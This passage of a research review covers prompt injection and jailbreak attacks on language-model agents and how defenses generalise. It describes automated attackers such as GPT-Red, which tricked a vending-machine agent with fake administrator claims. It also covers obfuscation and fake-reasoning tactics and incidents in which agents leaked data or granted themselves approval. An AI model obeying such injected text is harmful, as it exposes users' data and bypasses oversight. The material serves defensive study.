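According to Wang and colleagues, such attackers usually need tens of thousands of queries to a target and transfer poorly to other models. PISmith, one of the strongest, trains a separate attacker for each target. On AgentDojo, it succeeded 78% of the time on GPT-4o mini and 81% on GPT-4.1 nano within ten tries. PIMiner, which hadn't trained on either model, reached 73% and 63%. The PISmith figures come from its developers' own tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a general library can get fairly close to the success rate of an attacker trained for the target.

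Attacks can be as hard to transfer to new goals as to new models. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to attack other models. Training raised its success rate from 34% to 85% on the kinds of harmful goals it had practiced, but only from 21% to 29% on new kinds.

The tests weren't equally strict. A language model judged success on the familiar goals, while fixed detection programs judged it on the new ones. The system had also changed some new goals so much that the programs no longer tested for them. But the attacker's success on some new goals peaked early in training, while its success on familiar ones kept rising. Padmakumar and colleagues interpret this as a sign that longer training fitted the attacker too closely to its practice goals.

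On familiar goals, attackers trained against other models transferred less well to Gemma 3 12B than to Qwen3-8B, but this difference disappeared on new goals.

### GPT-Red and its many opponents

OpenAI tried to avoid this narrowness by training an attacker, GPT-Red, against a varied group of models (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). OpenAI based the attacker on GPT-5.5 and rewarded it for successful attacks, while rewarding the defending models for resisting them and still finishing their ordinary tasks. GPT-Red could test and revise drafts before submitting an attack. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent main models.

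In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When only the attacker was learning, it became good at breaking the model it faced but did worse against others. With several defenders, it had an incentive to find each one's weaknesses.

Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of their attacker against nine fixed models, then tried the attacks it had written for one model on the other eight. Many didn't transfer. The attacker had learned to write different text for different models, so the part it could reuse on a new target was its method of finding weaknesses. That method is broader than a strategy in the usual sense, because it includes how to test a model and choose what to try next.

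The final GPT-Red also worked in unfamiliar settings. In scenarios from the human competition, it found more successful attacks against GPT-5.1 than the human participants or GPT-5.5 did, even when GPT-5.5 could also test its drafts. On ten new data-theft tasks, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

In another test, GPT-Red attacked an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practiced in a simulation, then got the real agent to cut a price to $0.50, order an expensive item and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The attack used false information to make its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. This authority claim worked in a setting unlike those used in training, after GPT-Red adapted it.

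The evidence on new models is weaker. Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on GPT versions that weren't part of that training, up to GPT-5.2. The attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. Because the test used fixed text and only OpenAI models older than GPT-5.5, it doesn't show how GPT-Red would do against another company's model or a stronger successor.

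OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red then succeeded less than 4% of the time on GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios. GPT-5.6 also resisted more than half of the attacks in each group that the researchers had kept out of training, and up to 89% in some. These groups included stronger attacks, new datasets and all of agentic coding. It resisted 95.9% of attacks that fake the model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which hadn't trained on attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors.

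Some of the gains may come from other differences between the models rather than from GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 is still vulnerable to other attackers, as the results quoted by Schneier on Security showed.

### Strategy, feedback or extra tries?

Attackers with strategy libraries usually also get feedback and several tries, and either could explain their success. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared prompt injection attacks against eight defenses, mostly with the small model Qwen3-4B as the target. One attack used a fixed template that combined several known tricks. Another rewrote each injection using ten strategies. If every version failed, the attack revised them according to whether the defense had caught the injection or the model had ignored it.

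Across 13 datasets, the fixed template succeeded an average of 72% of the time without a defense, and the strategy attack 99%. Against PISanitizer, a defense that tries to remove injected text, the rates were 4% and 86%.

To see what feedback can do without a list of strategies, Geng and colleagues also adapted PAIR and TAP to prompt injection. These are the success rates on one set of questions, leaving out a defense that blocked every attack but also much of the ordinary text:

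| Defense | Plain instruction | Fixed template | PAIR | TAP | Strategy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 97% | 87% | 85% | 100% |
| PISanitizer | 4% | 1% | 5% | 5% | 85% |
| SecAlign++ | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| DataFilter | 74% | 24% | 71% | 66% | 93% |
| PromptArmor | 77% | 60% | 82% | 76% | 100% |
| DataSentinel | 47% | 15% | 63% | 50% | 78% |
| PromptGuard | 24% | 0% | 52% | 43% | 100% |
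| PIGuard | 15% | 0% | 15% | 14% | 71% |

The fixed template is a poor baseline because most of the defenses stopped it more often than they stopped a plain instruction, and its familiar tricks may have made it easier to recognize. Across the seven defenses, the plain instruction succeeded 35% of the time on average, PAIR 41%, TAP 37% and the strategy attack 77%. Rewriting with feedback but no list of strategies added little on average, although it helped considerably against PromptGuard.

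Some of the strategy attack's remaining lead could come from extra tries. It tests at least one version of each of its ten strategies before it starts revising, and the comparison doesn't equalize the number of tries. But in some cases PAIR would need many more tries to close the gap. If its 5% success against PISanitizer came from one batch of tries, and each further batch had the same independent chance, it would take about 37 batches to reach 85%. It would take about eight against PIGuard and only about two against DataFilter or DataSentinel. Real tries aren't independent, so the true numbers would probably be higher. The strategies probably account for much of the lead against PISanitizer, but a modest difference in tries could explain the lead against DataFilter and DataSentinel.

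The strategy attack also received specific advice on whether to make its text less noticeable or more forceful. Feedback can help even when the strategies and the maximum number of tries stay the same. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, compared with trying the 16 original skills in random order, learning which to try first raised success within ten tries from 63.9% to 72.0% on one benchmark and from 60.7% to 68.1% on the other.

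A string optimized for the target can still beat a strategy. On a set of news articles, GCG succeeded 86% of the time against SecAlign++, compared with 44% for the strategy attack. But against PISanitizer, GCG succeeded only 11% of the time on the same articles, while the strategy attack always worked.

Geng and colleagues didn't try the strategy attack on other models, so their results only address how useful the strategies are on one target. To measure transfer, researchers would have to run the attack on several unseen models alongside a control attacker that has no strategies.

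## Do defenses trained on known strategies stop new attacks?

A defender can use collected attacks to train a model to refuse them, or to train a separate classifier that blocks them before they reach the model. Whether either defense stops a new attack depends on how that attack differs from the collected ones. Suppose the operator of the customer-service bot trains a filter on notes from the fake web team. The next attacker might send the same note with a different request, claim authority in new words, or give the bot a persona instead.

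Some tests cover only the easiest case, a new request in a familiar attack format. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trained a model on 100 harmful requests in jailbreak form and tested it on 100 others in the same format. Success on such a test means that the defense doesn't depend on the particular request, but it doesn't show whether the defense would recognize the same strategy in other words, or a different strategy.

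### New variants of a known strategy

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a defender can react after seeing an attack work. They used six jailbreak strategies, including automated rewriting, encoded requests and gradual steering over several turns. In the hardest version, the defender saw only one successful example of each strategy. A language model summarized each example's strategy and wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks with other harmful requests, a step they call proliferation. The researchers then built five defenses from these attacks and a set of harmless prompts.

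Each defense faced two kinds of new attack. Familiar attacks used the same procedure as the examples but with different requests. Altered attacks changed the procedure, for instance by encoding the request with a different code. The best defense was a classifier that screened each prompt. After fine-tuning on one example per strategy, it cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% and of altered attacks by 93.6%, averaged over three target models.

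Another defense used text patterns that a language model wrote to match the examples. After one example, it cut the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but it lost much more of its effect on altered attacks than the classifier did. The classifier depended on the generated variants. When it trained only on the original examples, familiar and altered attacks together succeeded 12% of the time. Adding 1,000 variants per strategy reduced that to about 1.3%.

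This is good evidence that a few examples can protect a model against many rewordings. Each altered attack was a variant of a strategy the defense already had examples of, although Peng and colleagues call these attacks "out-of-distribution". They never tested the defense on a strategy missing from its examples, so we can't predict from their experiment what happens when an attacker switches to a new one.

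### Strategies left out of training

In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) trained a small classifier to distinguish prompt injections from harmless prompts, using a synthetic dataset with 16 categories. The classifier made no mistakes on a random sample of prompts like those in training. Its accuracy fell to 75.5% on a test set that included encoded instructions, instructions split into pieces and attacks in other languages, all types of attack absent from training. Labeling every prompt in that set an attack would have scored 66.0%.

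The classifier still caught all 323 attacks of familiar types. Of the new types, it caught 88.1% of the split instructions but only 18.2% of the encoded ones. This may be because split instructions still contain readable words found in other attacks, while encoded ones don't.

Adding 24 examples of split and encoded attacks to the training data raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test containing those two attack types and harmless prompts. Changing the amount of other training data or the size of the classifier made no comparable difference. A defender with a collection like this one would therefore gain more from a few examples of a missing strategy than from many more examples of strategies it already includes.

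In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran a broader test with 18 existing datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the activations of four language models, leaving out one dataset at a time. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC for telling malicious prompts from harmless ones (where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.996 on datasets included in training to 0.912 on those left out. With the other three models, it fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

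Two datasets can contain the same strategies in different formats, so testing on a new dataset doesn't necessarily test a defense against new strategies. Fomin found that another classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. The defenses may therefore have achieved some of their high scores on familiar data by recognizing the dataset rather than the attack. The results were also hard to predict. When one dataset of agent attacks was left out of training, the classifier for Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of that dataset's attacks, and the one for Qwen 3.5 2B caught none.

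Attacks that a detector misses can be as dangerous as those it catches. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), injections that got past one widely used detector worked on a small Qwen model 44% of the time, compared with 37% for those it flagged. This difference could be due to chance.

Detectors handle gradual change in attacks better than a sudden switch. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks, mostly from websites where people shared them during 2023, and trained a detector on the first month. When set to flag only one harmless prompt in 1,000, it caught 95.8% of jailbreaks from the following months, or 99.7% when they retrained it every week on its own past decisions. But 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates, so many tests paired a familiar template with a new request.

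The retrained detector did far worse on two automated attacks that were not in its training data. It caught 14% of successful GCG suffix attacks and 10% of successful attacks from AutoDAN, which generates jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm.

Piet and colleagues also built a monitor that checks what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. When a model gives a harmful answer, the monitor replaces the original request with ten other harmful ones and counts how many kinds of harmful answer the model gives. It caught 79% of successful GCG attacks and 51% of successful AutoDAN attacks, while flagging about 1% of harmless prompts. But it acts only after the model has produced a harmful answer, and it missed more of the human-written jailbreaks than the detector did.

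At least one detector works well on unfamiliar attacks. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to extract an operator's hidden instructions. The researchers left each of four attack families out of training in turn, and the detector caught an average of 99.98% of the attacks in the missing family, with no false alarms. All four families have the same goal, which may help the detector recognize an attack even when the method is new.

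### Safety training that checks the answer

A defender can also train the model itself. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) taught models to briefly summarize the answer they would give, check that summary against a safety policy, and only then answer or refuse. The user sees only the final reply. This check could help with unfamiliar strategies because even if a jailbreak disguises the request, the answer has to contain the harmful content to be useful to the attacker.

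The training data included three named attack methods and a large collection called WildJailbreak. The researchers then tested Llama 3.1 8B on these three methods and on three others:

| Attack method | In the training data? | Unsafe replies before training | Unsafe replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Yes | 74% | 30% |
| PAP | Yes | 35% | 3% |
| GPTFuzzer | Yes | 86% | 4% |
| ReNeLLM | No | 34% | 12% |
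| TAP | No | 58% | 15% |
| DeepInception | No | 48% | 1% |

The average rate of unsafe replies fell by about 80% for both the attack methods in the training data and the unseen ones. Further training with reinforcement learning brought the rate below 1% for all three unseen methods.

But a new method may use an old strategy. TAP is closely related to PAIR, and DeepInception puts requests inside layers of fiction. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports nearly 5,000 tactics in WildJailbreak, so the model had probably seen something similar to all three. The experiment is good evidence that varied safety training works against new attack programs, but weaker evidence that it works against new strategies.

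The answer check itself seems to have helped. Cao and colleagues trained a model to check its answers using only 63,000 WildJailbreak examples, and it resisted several attack methods better than another version of Llama trained on 262,000 WildJailbreak examples without the check. The version without the check gave unsafe replies to 40% of TAP attacks and 32% of ReNeLLM attacks. Adding examples of PAIR, PAP and GPTFuzzer further improved the answer-checking model's resistance to TAP and ReNeLLM, although this also meant it had more training data.

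By contrast, the models in *Self-Jailbreaking* were trained in safety reasoning only on plain harmful requests, and they resisted WildJailbreak's varied tactics less well than they resisted some common attacks. Varied training may also have helped GPT-5.6, which was trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

### Filters that look for unusual text

Some filters don't learn from examples of strategies at all, but rely on the odd appearance or fragility of optimized strings. One common measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text surprising:

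perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token)

If the model gives each token in a text a probability of one in 1,000, the text's perplexity is 1,000. Nearly 90% of GCG strings in an earlier study exceeded that. A role-play request in ordinary sentences doesn't have unusually high perplexity, so a threshold low enough to catch it would also catch a lot of harmless text.

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audited this filter and five other defenses. They ran 100 readable jailbreaks from public sources on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Without a filter, the attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time on average. With the five single-prompt filters, each tested separately, the average ranged from 10.7% to 16.0%. The perplexity detector flagged none of the attacks at any of the five thresholds tested.

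The other four filters alter the prompt. Two change characters or delete the end of the text, which helps when the attack depends on a fragile string. The remaining two have a language model restore or paraphrase the prompt. This can destroy a string, but it is supposed to preserve the prompt's meaning, so it also preserves an attack that works through meaning.

Four of the six models refused all 100 attacks even without a filter, so filters could not improve their results. Most of the evidence therefore comes from Phi-4 and Granite 4.1. One of the rewriting filters halved attack success on Granite, from 56% to 28%, which is too large a change to be luck. With the same filter, attack success on Phi-4 rose from 24% to 36%. Attacks succeeded more often with a filter than without one in 11 of the 30 model-filter pairings, though some of these increases could be chance.

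The sixth defense monitors whole conversations. Pratap and colleagues tested it on 6,000 conversations in which the attacker split a task over four turns. The monitor flagged 12.1% of the conversations where the attack succeeded and 15.1% of those where it didn't. The attacker had harmful intentions in both groups, so the second figure isn't a normal false-alarm rate. The monitor's developers had reported 93% success on their own benchmark, but they hadn't specified how to combine evidence from several turns. Pratap and colleagues therefore had to choose a rule, and their choice may partly explain the low detection rate.

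Which of two defenses works better can depend on the type of attack. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared attacks generated by a genetic algorithm and by a language model. The genetic algorithm's attacks had a 3% success rate against a guard model and 75% against a prompt that encouraged the target to refuse. The language model's attacks had a 19% success rate against the guard and 7% against the prompt. The language model tried a median of 24 candidates per harmful request, compared with 720 for the genetic algorithm, so extra tries can't explain its greater success against the guard.

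### Does naming the technique improve detection?

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, tested whether a taxonomy of jailbreak techniques helps a model recognize attacks. They had 48 students attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English, in 1,364 conversations, most of them in Italian. They then gave GPT-5 the user's messages from 91 conversations in which a jailbreak succeeded and asked it to name the technique or label the conversation benign.

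GPT-5 recognized 60 of the 91 as jailbreak attempts (65.9%) without the taxonomy and 71 (78.0%) with the taxonomy in its instructions. The taxonomy helped in 13 cases and hurt in two, and a split that uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

But the test contained no harmless conversations, so a detector that called every conversation a jailbreak would have scored 100%. The taxonomy may simply have made GPT-5 more likely to flag any conversation. The researchers had also refined the taxonomy using attacks from the same challenge, so it might help less with attacks from elsewhere.

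In a second task, GPT-5 had to identify which techniques were about to succeed, and it wasn't good at this. It found 22% of the correct broad families without the taxonomy and 26% with it. For more specific techniques, the figure rose from 14% to 20%. Some of this gain may be due to scoring, because Giarrusso and colleagues had to match GPT-5's own labels to the taxonomy when it worked without the list. A taxonomy can apparently help a model detect that something is wrong even when the model can't reliably identify the technique.

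### The cost to legitimate users

Harmless conversations can resemble attacks. Novelists use role-play, teachers use it to practice difficult conversations, and researchers quote jailbreaks to study them. Suppose 50,000 of a service's daily conversations involve role-play, and 50 of those are attacks. A filter that blocks all role-play would stop the 50 attacks, but also 49,950 harmless conversations.

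Akhi's classifier made this kind of mistake after training on the 24 extra examples. In a test with new forms of encoding, the examples raised its detection of malicious prompts from 23.3% to 96.0%. But the share of harmless encoded prompts it let through fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. For harmless prompts with split instructions, the share fell from 76.7% to 35.3%. All 24 examples were malicious, and the training data contained no harmless prompts in those forms, so the classifier learned to treat the form as a sign of an attack.

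Cao and colleagues trained their version of Llama on data that included about 29,000 harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, more than a third of the total. Before reinforcement learning, the model answered 99.2% of such prompts in a test. STAIR-DPO, another safety-trained version, answered 89.6%. It also refused 36% of the harmless requests in a test called XSTest, compared with 6.4% for the original model. Harmless examples of a strategy may therefore be as important to a defender as malicious ones. But the jailbreak-style prompts covered many tactics, so a model with a high average could still often refuse one kind of fiction or research request.

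Peng and colleagues found that their best classifier hardly increased a chatbot's refusals of ordinary questions. That is encouraging for most users, but ordinary questions are a weak test of whether a defense blocks harmless prompts that resemble the attacks.

Telling a model to be more cautious also makes it reject more harmless inputs. When Cao and colleagues instructed DeepSeek-V3 to put safety before helpfulness, its rate of safe replies to two kinds of attack rose from 35% to 80%, but the share of harmless XSTest requests it answered fell from 94.8% to 81.2%. Fomin tried four sets of instructions for a model that judges whether a prompt is an attack. With the strictest set, the model caught 93% of indirect injections but also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

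## Can a taxonomy tell defenders what to fix first?

A defense can fail badly against a strategy that was missing from its training data, so defenders need to know what their data and tests leave out. A taxonomy of attacks is good for finding these gaps but less useful for deciding which to close first, because that also depends on how much harm an attack does, what a fix costs and how attackers respond.

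### Gaps in testing

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant. Participants knew how its defenses worked, and after each attempt they learned which steps had succeeded. To succeed fully, an email had to reach the assistant, get past the defenses and make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. Fewer than 1% of the 370,724 submissions in the first phase did so.

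Damianakis and Psounis compared these emails with the attacks in 13 benchmarks, using the six classes of their taxonomy, PIAtlas. A language model labeled 8,663 attack templates, each of which could belong to several classes. In a sample of 300, its labels matched one researcher's on 97.7% of class decisions. The table gives the share of templates in each class for four common agent benchmarks and for the competition:

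| Class | ASB | InjecAgent | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | Email competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation (commands and overrides) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing (imitating trusted formats) | 40% | 20% | 94% | 82% | 76% |
| Obfuscation (encoding, translating or rewording) | 0% | 0% | 8% | 9% | 69% |
| Social engineering (giving a reason to comply) | 0% | 0% | 89% | 64% | 67% |
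| Scenario framing (personas and fiction) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Output coercion (dictating the form of the reply) | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 12% |

Each of these four benchmarks covers two to four of the six classes, if a class counts as covered when at least 5% of the benchmark's templates use it. None has a template with a persona or a fictional setting. AgentDojo and AgentDyn both cover obfuscation, but with only four templates in total. A defense that stops every attack in these benchmarks could therefore still fail against whole classes of attack.

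The largest gap is in obfuscation, which appears in 69% of the competition templates but only 5% of the templates from all 13 benchmarks. Correcting for labeling errors lowers the competition's figure to 63%. The sample also overrepresents emails that got the assistant to use its email tool. The live defenses probably encouraged participants to disguise their attacks, but the email task may also have contributed.

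Models that do well on standard benchmarks can do much worse against the competition's attacks. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, succeed less than 5% of the time in benchmarks such as AgentDojo. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed emails from the competition, 32% succeeded. For GPT-5, the figures were at most 0.2% on agent benchmarks and 23% on the emails. The tests differ in more than their mix of strategies, so the missing classes may explain only part of the gap.

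The emails could also help defenders test other kinds of agent. On GPT-4o, they worked 58% of the time in the original setting and 37% when the model acted as a simple coding agent. After a language model rewrote them for new goals, they worked 28% of the time for uploading a file and 45% for deleting a calendar event.

### Why frequency is a poor guide

The share of each attack class in the benchmarks depends on what their creators chose to generate, so obfuscation may be a serious threat even though it is rare there. For example, ASB supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 benchmark templates by combining five wrappers with 400 tool names, and none of the wrappers uses social engineering. Social engineering appears in about 30% of all the templates, but it would appear in about 52% without ASB.

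How often a strategy appears in a competition partly reflects what participants like to try. In the agent competition that Dziemian and colleagues analyzed, about 51% of attempts argued that the harmful action was justified, and about 5% faked the agent's reasoning. Fake reasoning had the higher success rate, 4.3% compared with 3.5%. But justifications were so much more common that they appeared in roughly 4,800 successful attacks, compared with about 600 for fake reasoning.

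Most attempts used more than one strategy, so a defense against false justifications might not have stopped 4,800 attacks. A small group of participants made most of the attempts, so their habits could have determined which strategies were common.

The email competition had a similar problem, because teams often worked on one level for a long time and then reused the winning strategy on others. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also calculated the share of teams that eventually beat each level, counting each team once no matter how many emails it sent.

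Attackers also change strategies when a defense blocks the old ones. Before the competition's second phase, the organizers strengthened the defenses and blocked the first phase's attacks and close paraphrases of them. When they later ran the original text classifier on emails that had triggered the email tool, it caught 60% of those from the first phase but only 43% from the second. A defender who had ranked strategies by their frequency in the first phase would have prepared for the wrong attacks.

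However, an attack that avoids one defense may be easier for another to catch. A detector that looks for signs of a changed task in a model's activations caught 76% of attacks in the first phase and 90% in the second. Disguising an attack may also weaken it. In the first phase, emails that the defenses flagged triggered the tool 19% of the time, compared with 4% for unflagged emails. Some of the unflagged emails were probably harmless tests of the defenses, so the true difference may be smaller.

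### What happened in real incidents

Damianakis and Psounis also applied their taxonomy to 13 prompt injection incidents that security researchers disclosed between 2024 and 2026. All 13 involved instruction manipulation, and five involved structural spoofing. Social engineering, scenario framing and output coercion each appeared in two, and obfuscation in one.

These counts offer little guidance on priorities. Instruction manipulation is the most common class, but it includes plain commands, so nearly every injection belongs to it. In many of the incidents, the clever part was how the text reached the model or how the stolen data got out:

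| Incident | What the text did | Delivery and escape route |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Presented the request as routine steps for a human reader | The assistant retrieved the email automatically, and data left through an approved image service |
| CamoLeak (GitHub Copilot Chat) | Told the assistant to answer only with images | Reviewers couldn't see the comment containing the text, and each image address revealed one character |
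| "YOLO mode" (GitHub Copilot) | Gave a plain instruction | The text was in a code comment, and the agent turned on a setting that approved its own actions |
| Page-text hijack (ChatGPT Atlas) | Addressed the agent by name | The text was fully visible on a web page |

In seven of the 13 incidents, at least one version of the attack hid its text from people. At least six ended with an agent leaking data or credentials. Developers could prevent many such leaks by restricting which addresses an agent can contact, or by requiring a person's approval before the agent changes its own permissions. These measures don't depend on how the attacker words the instruction.

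The incidents aren't a representative sample. They mostly involve products connected to tools, and researchers may be more likely to publicize an ingenious delivery method than an ordinary attack. The incidents are still useful because they include the damage done, which a collection of attack texts leaves out.

### An example of setting priorities

A company that wants to rank its fixes needs to know how often attackers use each strategy, how often it works, how many of the company's models it works on, how much harm it does and what a fix would cost. Suppose the company's agents face 10,000 attacks a month, using three strategies. All the numbers are invented:

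| | Fake formatting | Authority claims | Encoded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Success rate on vulnerable models | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Share of agents that run on vulnerable models | 60% | 100% | 25% |
| Harm per successful attack | $1,000 | $500 | $2,000 |
| Average harm per attempt | $30 | $10 | $25 |
| Total harm per month | $90,000 | $60,000 | $25,000 |
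| Cost of the fix per month | $30,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |

The average harm per attempt is the success rate times the share of vulnerable agents times the harm per success. For fake formatting, that is 0.05 × 0.60 × $1,000 = $30. The downsides of a fix include the legitimate messages it blocks.

Each simple measure puts a different strategy first. Authority claims are the most common, encoded instructions do the most harm per success, and fake formatting does the most total harm. If each fix stops its strategy completely and the attackers give up, the company should fix fake formatting first, which would save $90,000 − $30,000 = $60,000 a month.

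Suppose attackers switch to the next-best strategy they can manage once theirs is fixed. Those who used fake formatting switch to encoded instructions, those who used encoded instructions switch to authority claims, and those who used authority claims switch to plain instructions, which cause $2 of harm per attempt. Fixing fake formatting then reduces the harm per attempt from $30 to $25 across 3,000 attempts. This prevents $15,000 of harm, but the fix costs $30,000.

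| Fix | Net benefit if attackers give up | Net benefit if attackers switch |
|---|---|---|
| Fake formatting | $60,000 | −$15,000 |
| Authority claims | $40,000 | $28,000 |
| Encoded instructions | $20,000 | $10,000 |

Fixing fake formatting has gone from the best single fix to the worst, and authority claims are now the top priority. Fixing fake formatting could still be worthwhile if the company also fixes encoded instructions. Attackers who used either strategy would then have to fall back on authority claims, and the two fixes together would have a net benefit of $40,000. Their net benefits as single fixes add up to only −$5,000. A ranking of single fixes can therefore be misleading when attackers have alternatives.

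The result also depends on which techniques attackers can learn. If those who relied on authority claims switched to fake formatting rather than to plain instructions, fixing authority claims would increase the total harm by $120,000 a month. A taxonomy can help the company list the alternatives, but it doesn't include the success rates, costs or attacker skills needed to choose between them.

### Limiting the damage instead

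Some researchers argue that defenders should assume some attacks will succeed, and limit what a compromised agent can do. In the example, a measure that reduced the harm of every successful attack by 80% would prevent $140,000 of harm a month at current attack rates. It would still reduce harm by 80% if attackers switched strategies.

Damianakis and Psounis describe broad agreement that developers can contain prompt injection but can't solve it in practice. OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have said so publicly. Willison argues that an agent that can access private data, read untrusted content and send data out is unsafe no matter how much its model's behavior improves. On this view, a developer should remove at least one of these three capabilities.

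Dziemian and colleagues likewise call for systems that isolate untrusted text and restrict what agents can do, partly because the simulation attack worked in so many scenarios. One way to isolate the text is to fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside data. If the user asks for a summary of ten emails, the plan might be to fetch the emails, summarize them and show the result. An email may contain an instruction to forward a document, but the plan has no forwarding step and the email can't add one. This is true whether the email uses an authority claim, a persona or a new strategy.

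These limits don't stop every attack. The email could still influence the summary, for instance by getting the agent to leave out an urgent message. Damianakis and Psounis point out that even the strongest designs guarantee only that untrusted text can't redirect the agent's actions or the flow of data. The model can still confuse instructions with information.

Restrictions on tools are also harder to apply when the harmful action resembles the user's task. Dziemian and colleagues designed their scenarios this way. Removing an email-sorting agent's tool for marking messages as read would stop an attack that hides an urgent message, but the agent needs that tool to do its job. Attackers can also misuse routes that a developer has approved, such as the image service in EchoLeak.

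In a chat, the answer itself may be harmful. If someone gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, there is no tool to restrict, so the defense has to come from the model's own resistance and from filters on its inputs and outputs. Model-level defenses also reduce the number of attacks that the other limits have to contain.

Several of the email competition's defenses weren't tied to one attack strategy. On the level where participants had to steal a figure from another email, 60% of teams that tried eventually got past the text classifier protecting GPT-4o mini. When a language model judged each email instead, 32% succeeded, and with all the defenses together, 17% did. Across all levels, successful teams averaged 89 attempts before beating the classifier and 506 before beating the judge. In the second phase, nobody broke GPT-4o mini with all the defenses active, but the organizers had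 changed so many of them that it's unclear which changes mattered.

Combining defenses also increases false positives. At the competition's settings, the text classifier flagged none of 1,000 ordinary business emails and the judge flagged 5%, but 10% were flagged by at least one defense. A company that blocked one in ten legitimate emails would probably have to loosen some of its defenses.

When an agent has access to sensitive data, it usually seems better to start by limiting its actions, because the value of those limits depends less on defenders predicting the next attack strategy. Testing by strategy matters most for harm the limits can't prevent.

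### How organizations use attack categories

The nonprofit OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has ranked prompt injection first in every edition of its list for language model applications since 2023. Companies therefore have reason to take prompt injection seriously, but the category is too broad to show which fix should come first.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attack techniques against AI systems, is more specific and includes case studies. It has entries for two of the 13 incidents. The choice of catalog can affect what a company tests. Damianakis and Psounis found that ATLAS has a category for structural spoofing but the OWASP and NIST lists do not, even though about three quarters of the email competition's templates used this technique.

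FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards turns attack categories into a test. A model should resist the 67 jailbreak components from the AI Security Leaderboard and the combinations of them that an attacker could easily find. To limit testing, Timm and colleagues first try each combination on eight requests per domain. If it succeeds on at least half, they try it on 24 new requests, and if it again succeeds on at least half, they try it on the full set of 72.

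*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use the results to decide which models and domains to test most closely. The results point to some priorities. For example, random search would find a universal attack on Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain for about $24, while finding one on either of the two strongest models would probably cost more than $14,000, if one exists.

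Yet most of the fixes Timm and colleagues recommend aren't specific to one technique. They advise developers to monitor a model's reasoning and activations, screen its inputs and outputs, and train it to rank system instructions above the user's. They also say the strongest safeguards they tested seem to result from more than a year of work on layered defenses. A developer could therefore use the 67 components to find that its safeguards are weak, then improve them with measures that apply to many strategies.

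Companies can also use overall test results to manage risk. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* proposes doing this with the "resilience gap", or how much less safe a system becomes when someone tries to jailbreak it. A company could set a target for the gap, add a filter and repeat the test. AI developers also use automated attackers, such as Gray Swan's Shade, which Anthropic used to evaluate Claude Opus 4.5. An overall success rate can show that a system needs work, but defenders need results for each kind of attack to choose a specific fix.

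### Has anyone measured the benefit?

There seems to be no controlled evidence that using a taxonomy to set priorities makes AI systems more secure. The Minimal Standard is too new to provide any, because FAR.AI tested all the models before it published the standard in July 2026.

Some experiments support parts of the idea. In Akhi's experiment, a few examples of missing attack types greatly improved detection but also increased false alarms. OpenAI measured its models' progress against fake reasoning separately from other attacks. In both cases, categories helped researchers find a weakness or measure an improvement, but neither experiment tested whether a taxonomy led to better choices about what to fix.

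Taxonomies can also help produce new test attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues had a language model sort successful emails from the competition's second phase into 12 families of technique, then write 500 new attacks based on those families. Ninety of the attacks worked on GPT-5.4 mini and 10 worked on GPT-5.2. They didn't have the same model write 500 attacks without the taxonomy for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much the categories helped. Damianakis and Psounis also propose searching for attacks class by class, but they haven't yet compared this with an unguided search.

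To test this directly, researchers could give two similar security teams the same system, budget and time, but give only one team a taxonomy. After both teams fixed what they considered most urgent, new attackers would try to break the two systems. The researchers would then compare the harm from successful attacks and the number of legitimate requests each system blocked.

Even this would require agreement on how to measure the result. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work or to compare them across models.

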